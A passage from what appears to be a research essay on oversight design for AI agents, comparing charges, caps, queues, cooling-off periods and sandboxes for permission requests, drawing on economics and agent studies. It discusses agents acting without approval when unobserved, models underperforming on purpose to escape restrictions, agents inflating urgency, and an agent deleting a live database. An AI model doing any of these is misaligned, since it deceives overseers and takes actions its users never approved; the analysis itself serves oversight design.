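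The amount of money at stake did change. Awards under £3,000 fell from 34% of successful race discrimination claims to 8%, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760. Tribunals could order a losing employer to repay the fee and were normally expected to, so the fee was close to a refunded charge. But a government study from before the fees found that only about half of winners were paid in full, even after taking steps to enforce the award. To see why small awards became rarer, suppose a winner has a 50% chance of receiving the award and the fee, and otherwise receives nothing.

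| Award at stake | Fee | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| £500 | £390 | 88% |
| £900 | £390 | 60% |
| £4,831 | £1,200 | 40% |
| £13,760 | £1,200 | 16% |

A worker with an 80% chance of winning £500 would lose £34 on average by claiming, while one with a 20% chance of winning £13,760 would gain £296. The fee therefore deters the first worker but not the second, even though the first has the stronger claim. Some claims, such as one for a written statement of job terms, bring no money, so paying a fee to make them would never be worthwhile financially.

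The county courts, which also hear small claims, avoid some of this by scaling the fee to the amount claimed. An online claim for up to £300 cost £50 at the time. The government's lawyers couldn't explain how it had set any of the tribunal fees.

The people who set the fees also assumed in their impact assessment that tribunal cases benefit only those directly involved. The UK Supreme Court called this kind of view "demonstrably untenable". Employers respect workers' rights partly because they know a worker could bring a claim, and a decision in one case guides thousands of people who never go to a tribunal. A worker deciding whether to pay £390 has no reason to consider these wider benefits, just as an agent has no reason to consider the harm a human's refusal would prevent if that harm doesn't affect its score. The court held the fees unlawful because they effectively prevented access to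 justice.

### Medical care and disability benefits

People also make poor use of a price if they can't tell which requests are worthwhile. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment (1974–1982), researchers randomly assigned about 2,750 American families to insurance plans. Some got free care, and others paid as much as 95% of their bills until they reached a yearly spending limit. Families on the 95% plan used about 30% less care, measured in dollars, than those with free care.

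Participants who had to pay for care cut back on effective and less effective care by roughly the same proportion. The average participant's health didn't measurably suffer, but among the poorest and sickest, those with free care did better on some measures, including control of high blood pressure.

A patient and a doctor mostly want the same thing, unlike a spammer and a recipient. The patients didn't know which visits would help, and high blood pressure often has no symptoms to warn them. A fee can screen out worthless requests only if the person asking can tell which ones are worthless. The overconfident coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested would have the same kind of trouble, because they were about as confident when they failed as when they succeeded.

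A burden can even keep out the better requests. Deshpande and Li studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. The closings made it harder to apply but didn't change the rules for qualifying. In areas that lost an office, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%, compared with areas that lost one several years later.

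In each postal area, that meant 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals every three months. If the closings reduced approvals only by discouraging people from applying, about 79% of those who gave up would have qualified, compared with roughly half of all applicants. But some of the lost approvals may have been for people who still applied but got less help with their paperwork. The closings most affected people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

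The added burden looks small. The average wait at nearby offices rose by less than five minutes. Driving to the nearest office took ten minutes longer, though the trip by public transport took 37 minutes longer. Deshpande and Li estimate that applicants who gave up acted as if their time were worth $100 an hour, far more than most of them could have earned.

Whether the closings did harm overall depends on who should receive disability benefits. By the government's own standard of disability, the closings' costs to society were 5.4 times their benefits. If only people with the most severe disabilities deserve support, the closings did more good than harm. Likewise, a designer can't tell whether charging an agent for its requests improved them without first deciding which requests deserve a reviewer's time.

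### When a small burden helped

An experiment in Indonesia had a much better result. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) found that when people had to apply for a cash benefit, the money went to substantially poorer people than when enrolment was automatic, even though both groups had to pass the same asset test.

In a 2013 draft, Alatas and colleagues describe an experiment in 400 villages. In half the villages, chosen at random, people who wanted the benefit had to travel a few kilometres and queue, which took about half a day. In the other half, officials listed possible recipients, visited them at home and enrolled those who passed the test. Recipients in the villages that required applications consumed 21% less per person than recipients in the other villages. The very poorest households were also twice as likely to receive the benefit where applications were required,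 but only about 60% of them applied.

The test kept richer people from applying more than the queue did. The benefit was worth about $130 a year for six years, or $780 in total. For someone with a 40% chance of passing the test, applying is worth $312 on average, which easily justifies spending half a day. For a richer person with a 1% chance, it is worth about $8, which may not justify the trip. Alatas and colleagues' model of people's choices also suggests that richer people mostly stayed away because they expected to fail.

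Placing the application site further away reduced applications but didn't screen applicants any better, because it put off rich and poor in roughly equal proportions. A short trip was enough to keep away people who expected to fail, and the extra distance only discouraged people with good claims.

This seems to favor a small charge on permission requests, provided that the reviewer is accurate. An agent that expects a refusal would stop asking, just as the richer villagers did. But when a villager who expects to fail the test stays at home, nobody is worse off, whereas an agent may go ahead without asking if no approval gate stops it.

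### What the agent has at stake

In each case, the fee or burden favoured requests that the people making them believed were worth more to them. This improved the mix only when those were also the requests that the people answering wanted. The test in Indonesia ensured that they were, but at the tribunals the money at stake had little to do with the strength of the claim.

The next table applies this to an agent that loses 2 points for each request. The reviewer refuses the harmful action 80% of the time. If the action goes ahead, the agent gains 100 points and the user loses 100. The user's column also includes 2 points for the reviewer's time. The last column is for the case where nobody would detect an unapproved action.

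| Request | What asking is worth to the agent, before the charge | What it is worth to the user | Does the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful action behind a gate | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| A needless check on a harmless action | 0.5 | −2 | Only if asking is free |
| A risky action whose danger the agent underestimates | 1 | 7 | Only if asking is free |
| A harmful action behind a gate | 20 | −22 | Yes |
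| A harmful action that the agent could take without asking | −80 | 78 | No |

The charge removes the needless check, as intended, but it also removes the worthwhile request about the risky action, because the agent gains little from either request. It has no effect on either of the harmful actions. Behind the gate, the agent gains so much from the action that it would still ask unless the charge exceeded 20 points, and a charge that high would also stop the useful request. Without the gate, the agent already does better by not asking, and a charge only increases that advantage.

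Changing the charge therefore can't make up for an agent with the wrong preferences. A designer can change an agent's preferences through training, whereas a government has to take claimants' preferences as they are. If training makes the agent value a request roughly as the user does, a charge for the reviewer's time should separate its worthwhile requests from its worthless ones quite well. But the designer can't easily check whether training has done this.

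*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to give incentives to an agent when nobody knows what it wants or what it can do. It treats a request for approval as one of several kinds of report that an agent might make strategically. The model shows what happens when a designer charges for an action without knowing the agent's preferences, but it doesn't include a charge for asking.

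Suppose the right amount to spend on an order is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, only the agent knows the amount, and the agent always wants to spend $25 more. If the designer knows about the $25, the best simple spending limit is $75, which cuts the average squared error by a third. A charge of the right size on each dollar spent can remove the error completely by offsetting the agent's wish to overspend. But if the agent wants to spend $60 too much, the same charge leaves it overspending by $35, and if it wants to spend the right amount, the charge makes it underspend by $25. So a charge can work better than a limit when the designer knows the agent's bias, but it can create an error where there was none when the designer doesn't.

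The size of the charge is rarely the obstacle. Bergemann and colleagues note that rewards for an AI agent can be as large as the designer likes and need not cost any money. A developer can deduct a million points for a request, whereas no government could charge a worker a million pounds to bring a claim. In one of their examples, several agents have information about each other, and large enough rewards can bring about any behaviour the agents are capable of. This requires the designer to know what each possible kind of agent believes about the others, which is difficult when the agents' preferences are unknown. Some training methods also rescale rewards, so deducting a million points may have no more effect than deducting a hundred.

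A further problem is that an agent can hide an ability, though it can't fake one it lacks. Suppose agent A can place orders of up to $80 and wants to overspend by $10, while agent B can place orders of up to $100 and wants to overspend by $40. A designer who could tell them apart would let A spend $80 and limit B to $60. But if the designer sets limits using a test of ability, B can do badly on purpose and get A's limit of $80. If the two agents are equally likely, the designer's best option is to limit both to about $71, which is too strict for A and too generous for B.

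The test works if more capable agents are less biased. The designer can then give the looser limit to agents that do well, and a weaker agent can't pass itself off as a stronger one. Nobody knows whether more capable models will be less biased in the future, but Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. If a designer charged weaker agents less for asking because they need more help, a capable agent could get the discount by failing the test on purpose.

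## How should several agents share one reviewer?

While a reviewer is answering one agent, the others have to wait. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex users, found that about two thirds of individual and organisational users never had two agents working at once. But in another group of users, only about 11% kept to one agent at a time, and nearly 29% ran five or more at some point. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that the main problem in overseeing many agents is deciding which ones deserve attention.

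How long an agent waits depends mostly on how busy the reviewer is. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check AI output:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + s²)/2 × m

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent on requests, m is the average time to answer one, and s is the standard deviation of the answer times divided by m. Suppose requests arrive at random, m is two minutes, and s is 1. The formula then gives the average wait, and the total delay that one more request causes for other agents.

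| Share of the reviewer's time taken up | Average wait | Delay that one more request causes for others |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 8 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 180 minutes |

The same request does 45 times as much harm to other agents when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time as when the reviewer is busy half the time, so no flat charge can suit both cases.

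*The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) showed that customers who consider only their own wait make a queue too long, and that a charge for joining can correct this. Suppose an answer is worth 20 minutes of waiting to each agent, and the reviewer takes two minutes on average. A self-interested agent will join the queue if it finds fewer than ten requests there. If requests arrive as fast as the reviewer can answer them, the agents do best as a group when newcomers stay away once there are four requests. This raises their total benefit, minus the waiting, by nearly half. A charge equal to 12 minutes of waiting has this effect, because an agent that finds three requests breaks even by joining and one that finds four loses two minutes.

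Naor notes that such a charge makes sense only if some customers can go without service. Charging for mandatory requests wouldn't shorten the queue. Naor also assumes that staying away does no harm, but an agent that skips review can cause harm.

### When a single agent should ask

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang study agents that can ask clarifying questions or look for the answers themselves. In their main example, a manager has several agents, each handling a different purchase. One agent has to choose a supplier but doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders.

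In each period, each agent can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as adding up each supplier's price and shipping. It can also send the manager a question and keep working while it waits. The manager is available only in some periods, at random, and answers at most one question in each. A central controller decides what every agent does and which question the manager answers.

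Each period of delay reduces the score, more so for urgent tasks, and so does each search. Sending a question reduces it because it interrupts the manager, and receiving an answer reduces it again because answering takes the manager's time. If the agent finds the answer before the manager replies, it withdraws the question and avoids the second deduction.

Suppose an agent's only remaining task is to find the delivery time. There is a 60% chance that the records contain it, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. Each period of delay counts as a loss of 1, each search as 0.1 and each answer as 1, and the manager is available half the time. The charge for sending a question then determines how long the agent should search before asking.

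| Charge for sending a question | Failed searches before asking | Chance that one more search would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 0 | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 21% |
| 8 | 3 | 8% |
| 60 | 6 | 1% |

An agent that has already asked should keep searching while the manager is away until five searches have failed, whatever the charge for asking. With a charge of 60 points, an agent that hasn't asked yet makes a sixth search, because a 2% chance of succeeding and avoiding the charge is worth slightly more than the extra period of delay.

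With a charge of 60, the agent sends a question 41% of the time instead of every time. But in nearly all the cases where it asks, the answer isn't in the records, so the charge only delays the question by six periods. The model doesn't allow guessing, which a real agent might well do before its sixth search.

### Why better agents may ask more

One might expect an agent with other work to do to put off asking, since it can keep busy while it searches. Wang and colleagues show that it may do better to ask sooner. Suppose one search is enough to tell whether the records contain the answer, the chance that they do is 50%, and each of the two charges is 1. The other numbers stay the same. These are the average total costs of the agent's options:

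| The agent's situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work, and it can withdraw the question | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One period of other work, but it can't search after asking | 3.60 | 4.00 |

An agent with no other work should search first, because it would otherwise sit idle and the search may save the manager an interruption. An agent with other work should ask first, because searching would take time it needs for that work, and the manager may answer while it works.

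The last two rows show the effect of letting the agent withdraw its question. If asking means giving up the search, the agent searches first, and the manager has to answer 50% of the time. If the agent can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question, it asks first, and the manager has to answer 75% of the time. The average cost still falls from 3.60 to 3.55 because the agent finishes sooner.

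That saving is small, but in single-agent tests where the agent could search repeatedly, withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting, by about 2% to 7% on average. In 19% to 40% of settings, it also raised the number of answers the manager gave. Adding a period of other work raised the number of answers in at least 88% of settings.

The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent asks. In the example, a developer who chose the design with the fewest interruptions would reject withdrawal, even though it makes the agent slightly better.

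Some of this should carry over to permission requests. An agent can ask early for permission to delete the old build files and carry on with other work. It can't get that permission by searching, but it could withdraw the request if it found a way to do the task without deleting anything. However, if the agent asks early, the reviewer may approve an action before the agent has read something that makes the action unsafe, like the supplier's note in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example.

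### The price of shared attention

To account for other agents, Wang and colleagues calculate a "pairwise price of shared attention". This is the extra cost when two tasks share one person instead of each having their own:

price = V(both tasks, one person) − V(first task alone) − V(second task alone)

where V is the lowest expected cost.

Suppose two agents can do nothing more until the manager answers them. Each period of delay loses 4 points on the first agent's task and 1 point on the second's, and the manager is available half the time. The manager should answer the first agent first, because its task is more urgent. The second agent then waits two extra periods on average and loses 2 points, so the price of the first agent's question is 2. If the manager were available only a quarter of the time, the price would be 4. If both agents had plenty of other work, the price would be close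 to zero, because the manager could probably answer both before either needed the answer.

A third agent now joins the queue and loses 2 points for each period it waits. It waits two extra periods behind the most urgent agent, so it loses 4 points, and it makes the least urgent agent wait two more periods, so that agent loses 2 points. If the new agent's score already counts its own delay, the right charge for its question is 2 points. If only the most urgent agent were waiting, the right charge would be zero, because the new agent would delay nobody.

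These examples assume that only the manager can supply the answer, so they fit permission requests quite well. When agents can also search for answers, the best order can depend on which other tasks are waiting. In one example, task A is four times as urgent as task B, so the manager should answer A first. Then a third task, one-eighth as urgent as A, joins the queue. It needs the manager, whereas A's agent will probably find its answer in the records, so the manager should now answer B first and let A's agent search. No score based on each task alone can give the right order in both cases. However, adding a third task reversed the order of the other two in only 2% of the random cases that Wang and colleagues tested, so ranking questions by urgency may be good enough in practice.

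### How much the price saves

The Pairwise Coordination Policy adds up these prices to estimate future costs, and in each period picks the plan with the lowest estimated total. Wang and colleagues compared it with the best possible policy on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% at worst. They also tested three simple rules and a version of the policy that ignores the sharing.

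| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Plan for each agent as if it had its own person | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The savings of 18% to 31% come mostly from planning each agent's choices well. For these small groups, penalizing delays to other agents adds only about 1%. In a separate set of simulations, the savings from this penalty grew with group size, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

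The policy requires an estimate of how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues set that estimate 20 percentage points too low, the policy was 0.74% above the optimum on average and 10% above in the worst case. The version that ignores sharing was 0.53% above on average. A designer with poor estimates and only a few agents might do as well without the price.

They also ran a case study in which groups of four GPT-6.1 Sol agents chose suppliers. A search gave an agent six documents, such as drafts and outdated requirements, and the agent had to work out whether any of them stated the real limit on delivery time. A script that always gave the right answer stood in for the person. The agents chose the correct supplier all 640 times.

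The price made the largest difference when the person was available a quarter of the time and each search cost 1.5 points. A search had a 24% chance of success. Success would save 4.5 points for an agent with no other work, so a search was worth 1.08 points to that agent, less than its cost. Success would also save about 4 points for another agent waiting behind it, which raised the value of a search to about 2.04 points. The policy that ignored sharing never searched, while the pairwise policy searched 3.6 times per group and lowered the cost by 11% on average. When the person was always available and a search still cost 1.5 points, the two policies had identical costs.

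The 11% is imprecise because each setting had only ten groups, but the model predicts 9.4%. The case study adds evidence that agents can carry out such a plan with real documents. It doesn't test how people respond, because no person took part.

### When reviewers are careless

Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct and that the person never tires, but neither assumption holds for permission requests. A congestion charge could therefore be misleading when the reviewer is careless. If a reviewer who spends two minutes on each request is busy 90% of the time, and then starts approving everything after ten seconds, requests take up only 7.5% of their time and the queue almost disappears. A charge based on waiting time would fall to nearly nothing, even though the reviewer would no longer be stopping any bad requests.

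A reviewer might do this even without being tired. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute spent on one item delays all the others, so when the queue is long, a reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost checks fewer items and spends less time on each. This result comes from the model's assumptions, not from observing reviewers, but it suggests that a designer should measure the catch rate as well as the queue length.

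People also tend to answer several questions in one sitting, while the model allows one per period. If the manager clears the queue once an hour, an extra question may delay the others by only a minute or two. Submitting a question before the manager arrives then matters more than its place in the queue.

### Bids or a central controller

A central controller needs a lot of information about every task. Agents can instead bid for help. *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which each robot estimates how much better it would do with a person in control than on its own, and bids the difference. It also gives some weight to what the robots would learn about the person's skill. A controller then sends the person to the robot with the highest positive bid, and the others carry on alone.

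Bidding takes much less computation than planning for all the robots together. With two robots, bidding took two minutes per decision and did about as well as a joint planner that took 10.5. With three robots, the joint planner needed about 193 minutes. The pairwise policy takes 44 milliseconds per decision for 48 tasks, but it solves a simpler problem in which the person's abilities are already known.

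Costen and colleagues also compared bidding with the method in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021). That method ranks robots by how much they need help and assumes that the person's success rates are known. In a simulation with four robots, the average reward was −132 with bidding and −200 with the older method. The older method was at a disadvantage in this test because the person's success rates were unknown.

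Each robot plans as if help were always available, so its bid doesn't account for the queue. Each bid also depends only on that robot's own situation, so bids can't always produce the best order when the right priority depends on which other robots are waiting. This may not matter much, because the order rarely reversed in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Dishonest bids could be a larger problem. The robots cooperate and give up nothing when they win. Agents scored separately would have a reason to exaggerate, and Wang and colleagues' controller would have the same problem if it relied on agents to report their own urgency.

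Charging the agent answered first for the delay it causes can remove this incentive. Of the two agents, one loses 4 points per period of delay and the other loses 1. If the less urgent agent claimed to lose 5, the manager would answer it first. It would gain 2 points, but the other agent would lose 8. If it were charged those 8 points, it would do better to report its urgency honestly. *Decentralized Regulation of a Queue* shows that bidding for priority can produce both the best order and the best number of requests, at least when everyone's requests take the same time on average.

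There is still little evidence from systems in which several machines compete for a real person's attention. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) lists studying such systems as future work.

### Who should bear the charge

Wang and colleagues recommend a charge for each question, based on how much of the reviewer's attention it uses. In their model, the charge is part of the controller's calculation, and no agent can avoid it by guessing instead of asking. An agent's question does cause delay, but deducting the same charge from that agent's reward would bring back the incentive to act without permission.

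Splitting the charge equally among the whole team weakens this incentive, but it also gives each agent less reason to ask carefully. If 48 agents split a charge of 2 points, the one that asks loses about 0.04 points.

For permission requests, it seems better to include the full price in the controller's planning and deduct nothing from any agent's reward. The controller can then use the price to decide which request goes first and which agents should look for another way to do their tasks. It shouldn't be able to improve its score by letting an agent act without a required approval.

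The deployer should pay for the reviewer's time, because only the deployer can hire more reviewers. If a reviewer is busy 90% of the time and a second one takes half the requests, the average wait falls from 18 minutes to less than two. A charge on the agents could shorten the wait that much only by stopping a large share of the requests.

How the deployer pays for reviews also matters. In the example based on Naor's model, a company selling reviews to maximize its revenue would charge the equivalent of 16 minutes of waiting instead of 12. Agents would then stop joining the queue once it held two requests instead of four. A fee for each review would also tempt the deployer to loosen the agents' approval settings. Paying for reviewers' hours in advance avoids this, because an extra request then adds nothing to the bill.

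## Do caps and filters work better than a charge?

A cap limits how many requests an agent can send, and a filter determines which actions need a person's approval. In the one experiment that allows a comparison, a cap on clarifying questions did better than a rule that allowed a question only when its expected benefit seemed to exceed a fixed charge. Filters can remove most requests without discouraging the agent from asking, but they let some dangerous actions proceed without approval.

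### When a cap and a charge differ

Suppose an agent's first request on a hard task is worth 16 minutes, the second 15, and so on, and each takes four minutes of the reviewer's time. An agent that ignores the reviewer's time will send all 16, although only the first 12 are worth more than four minutes. The designer can limit it to those 12 with either a cap of 12 requests or a charge of four minutes per request. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that setting a price and setting a quantity have the same result when the regulator knows all the costs and benefits.

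A charge can work better than a cap when the designer can't tell in advance how much the agent will need to ask. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, and the first request on an easy task is worth only eight minutes, the second seven, and so on. With a charge of four minutes, the agent still sends the right number of requests, four on an easy task and 12 on a hard one. No single cap does as well. A cap of eight allows too many requests on easy tasks and too few on hard ones, and loses an average of eight minutes per task. The best cap, 12, is right for hard tasks but allows too many requests on easy ones, and loses an average of three minutes per task.

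Now suppose the reviewer can answer eight requests carefully, at one minute each, but every later request does as much harm as losing 20 minutes, because the reviewer starts to miss dangerous actions. A cap of eight is right for both tasks. A charge would have to be eight minutes to hold the hard task to eight requests, and the agent then wouldn't ask at all on the easy task.

| What a request costs the reviewer | Best flat charge | Average loss | Best cap | Average loss |
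|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four minutes each | 4 minutes | 0 | 12 requests | 3 minutes |
| One minute for the first eight, then 20 | 8 minutes | 14 minutes | 8 requests | 0 |

Weitzman's formula for the general case, adapted to requests, is

advantage of a charge = σ² × (v − h) / (2v²)

where σ² is the variance in what a request is worth, v is how fast the value of each further request falls, and h is how fast the harm it does rises. A cap is better when h is larger than v. In the first case above, σ² is 16, v is 1 and h is 0, so the charge is eight minutes better than a cap of eight. (Weitzman's regulator orders an exact quantity. An agent needn't use up its cap, which is why a looser cap loses only three.)

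Nobody has measured h for people who review an agent's requests. Turan's assumed fatigue curve would favour a cap, but we can't tell from Anthropic's early and late catch rates whether reviewers' attention falls gradually or suddenly.

Weitzman also found that a price does better when many independent producers contribute to the same total. If ten agents have two requests each, one with a hard task may run out while the others leave theirs unused. A charge or a shared budget of 20 requests would avoid this. The advantage disappears if all the agents need help at once, for example because a server they all use has failed.

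A charge adapts well only if the agent knows what its requests are worth, which overconfident agents don't. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering the flights may waste money, but offering a price and hoping that enough planes turn up could be a disaster. This is an argument for setting a minimum number of permission requests as well as a maximum, and mandatory requests provide that minimum.

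A designer could also combine a cap with a charge. A charge of one minute for each of the first eight requests and 20 minutes for each later one would be right for both tasks in the second case. Weitzman saw simplicity as the only reason to consider just a single price or a single quantity.

### What budgets did to customer-service agents

Zhang and colleagues tested question budgets on eight models in customer service for retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. The agents attempted each of 382 tasks three times. A simulated customer began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.8 questions per session. With a budget, the prompt stated the limit and the software refused questions beyond it.

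| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Task score (0 to 100) | Share of the total score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| None | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that agents that never asked still earned 72% of the score, so keeping 86% to 94% of it is less impressive than it sounds. Asking added 14 points, and a budget of one question lost half of them. But the questions that a budget of three cut off were worth only about half as much per unit of attention as the average question. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this budget suits users who would give up more than about two points of the score to save one unit of attention.

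Results varied widely around these averages, by task and by model. In online shopping, a single question kept 93% of the gain, because the agent could ask about size, colour and price in one message. In the other three areas it kept only 20% to 35%. GPT-6 Astra lost almost nothing under a budget of three questions, while Grok 4.3's score fell from 57.0 to 49.2. Models that ask well should get larger budgets, though giving each model its own best budget improved the overall result by less than one point. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked an average of 1.6 questions and gained 32 points, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5 points.

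Agents did little to get around the limit by packing more into each message. With a budget of one, the share of messages that contained several questions rose from 53% to 64%, but the total number of questions still fell by 68%. Telling an agent its limit can also encourage it to ask. In online shopping, the attention cost was 10% higher with a budget of three than with no limit, and only the wording of the prompt could have caused the increase.

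Mandatory exchanges, such as checking the customer's identity or getting a required confirmation, didn't count towards the budget. There were more than three of these per session, so a customer whose agent had a budget of one still answered about 4.5 messages, compared with 6.3 with no limit. If each mandatory exchange counted as one unit of attention, the savings would fall from 73% to 38%, from 52% to 27%, and from 36% to 17%.

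The cap's effect on confirmation questions is more worrying for permission requests. Requests for the customer to confirm something or respond to a suggestion fell from 24% of the agents' optional questions with no limit to at most 6% with a budget of one. That is a drop from about 0.7 per session to 0.05, much steeper than the drop in requests for information. Zhang and colleagues note that the cap mainly removed later questions, and an agent usually asks for confirmation late, just before it acts. An agent with one budget for all its questions may therefore use it up on details and have nothing left when it needs permission.

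### Setting a price on each question

Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on people's attention by only 16%. Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule that works much like a charge. The model estimated how much an answer would raise its confidence about what the customer wanted, and asked only if the increase was above a threshold. They adapted this rule from the value-of-information method that Dong and colleagues tested with good results on other tasks.

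In its original form, the rule didn't reduce the demand on human attention at all in customer service, partly because 82% of the best questions passed the threshold. In tests with three GPT models, Zhang and colleagues then raised the threshold and blocked every question that failed. Questions fell from 3.4 per session to 1.7 or 0.4, depending on the threshold. But the agents scored three to four points lower than agents with a simple budget that demanded the same amount of attention.

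The models' estimates seem to have been the problem. Among the questions that passed, estimated value did not correlate with how useful a separate judge found the question. A cap doesn't need such estimates, although the agent still has to choose which questions to ask. The comparison covers only one way of estimating value, and a model that could tell which questions would help might do better with a charge.

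A memory of earlier answers helped more. In another version, the model checked each question before asking it against a word-for-word record of the customer's replies and a summary of what it had found with its tools, and could then send, replace or drop the question. This cut the attention used by another 12.7% at the same budget, with no detectable loss in score compared with a plain budget that used the same attention. The review removed 20% of the least useful questions but only 5% of the most useful. It added about eight seconds and 15,000 tokens (word fragments that the model processes) per session. Without the memory, the review lowered the score slightly and removed good and bad questions at about the same rate.

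In online shopping, the review also mistook options listed on a product page for the shopper's choices, so it dropped questions about size when the page listed the sizes in stock. When Zhang and colleagues required a specific reason for dropping a question, three models' average score rose by 5.2 points. An agent that remembers earlier approvals could make a similar mistake and treat something it found in a file as permission.

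### When the budget runs out

Zhang and colleagues told agents that had used up their budget to continue with the information they had and their best judgement. That is usually tolerable for clarifying questions. For example, an agent tidying a software project might not know whether the user wants the log files named by date or by version. If it picks the date and that is wrong, renaming the files takes five minutes.

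The agent's next step is to delete the directory of old build files. If it goes ahead without asking, it could destroy about two days of work. The agent can use its best judgement to name some files, but that doesn't give it authority to delete something that belongs to the user. The user should make that decision, even if the agent has used up its budget for questions.

| When the budget is spent | Question about file names | Request to delete the directory |
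|---|---|---|
| The agent proceeds | The user may have to rename the files | The agent deletes the directory without approval |
| The agent stops | The task stalls over a detail | The directory is safe, but the task may be unfinished |
| The request waits in a queue | The user loses time over a detail | The user decides later |
| Another model decides | It has to guess too | It stops most dangerous deletions but misses some |

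Once an agent has used up its budget of permission requests, any further request should therefore be refused or queued. The agent can continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. If it were instead free to act without permission, an agent could avoid review by using up its requests on trivial matters first.

Claude Code falls back to manual approval after repeated blocks, so it brings a person in when there are signs of trouble, whereas Zhang and colleagues' limit stops the agent from asking a person after a few questions. If the agent is running unattended, Anthropic says that the program ends the session instead.

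### Rate limits and cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period stops a sender from repeating a request for a while after someone turns it down. Web browsers have used cooling-off periods for years because websites must ask before using a visitor's location or sending notifications. Ng (2017), in *Intent to Implement And Ship*, proposed that if a user closed a site's request for the same permission three times without answering, Google's Chrome browser should block that request for a week. The site would get the same result as if the user had closed the prompt again, so reaching the limit would not give it the permission. A user who changed their mind could still grant it in the settings.

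Chrome's usage data from before the change suggested that the rule would remove more than a quarter of the prompts that users dismissed, but fewer than 5% of those they allowed or blocked. These figures are forecasts rather than measured effects, based on the share of prompts in each group that had three or more earlier dismissals.

Chrome later made some notification prompts less noticeable instead of blocking them. *Shhh...be Quiet!* (Engedy, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that notification requests accounted for 74% of all permission prompts, but desktop users granted only 10% of them. The quiet version replaced the usual pop-up with a small message in the address bar. It appeared on sites whose requests people rarely granted, and for users who had refused three notification requests in a row within 28 days.

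*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the original experiment, refusals fell by 22.5% on desktop computers and 30% on Android phones, while permissions granted fell by only 3.7% and 5%, respectively. The change therefore spared users many unwanted decisions with little loss of the permissions they wanted to grant.

They then trained a model to predict which requests a user would refuse, based mainly on how that user had answered other requests over the previous 28 days. Chrome used it for 43% of notification requests on desktop and quieted 96% of those. More than 99% of the quieted requests were not granted. That figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because 51% of the users surveyed said they hadn't noticed the quiet prompt, so they couldn't have granted the request. But 84% rated the quieting at least moderately helpful, and only 10%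 felt very uneasy about it.

The same approach could work for agents if the action waits until a reviewer answers the quiet request. The reviewer could then look through less urgent requests when it suits them. A cooling-off period should cover only the refused action. If a user has refused three times to let an agent publish a report, the agent shouldn't ask again that day, but it should still be able to ask about deleting a database. The software would need to recognise the refused action even when the agent rewords the request.

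Attackers sometimes send floods of approval requests, hoping a tired or distracted person will accept one. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends number matching as a defence for login approvals in its fact sheet *Implementing Number Matching*. The login screen shows a number, and the user must type it into their phone to approve the login. Someone who isn't looking at that screen can't approve the request, and because every request has a new number, sending more of them doesn't help the attacker. Microsoft describes the method as a way to prevent accidental login approvals.

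An agent's software could similarly make the reviewer type a directory's name before the agent deletes it. That would show only that the reviewer read the name, not that they thought about the consequences. Typing would also take longer than clicking, so this makes sense only for rare and serious actions.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox reduces requests by making many actions harmless enough to need no approval. In OpenAI's sample of Codex actions, about 93% stayed inside the sandbox and needed no request. The agent receives no penalty for asking about the rest.

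But a sandbox takes work to maintain. Anthropic says that each new ability needs its own configuration, and that anything that needs access to the internet or the wider computer breaks the isolation. The sandbox also protects only what is outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes an incident in July 2025 in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during development work. The sandbox's settings had allowed the agent to change live systems, so the deletion crossed no boundary.

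Users also tend to widen these boundaries over time. Each click on "always allow" adds something the agent can do without asking, and the same survey found no production system with a principled way to narrow them again. Permissions that expire at the end of a task would be a simple fix, but they would bring back some of the prompts.

### Automated checks

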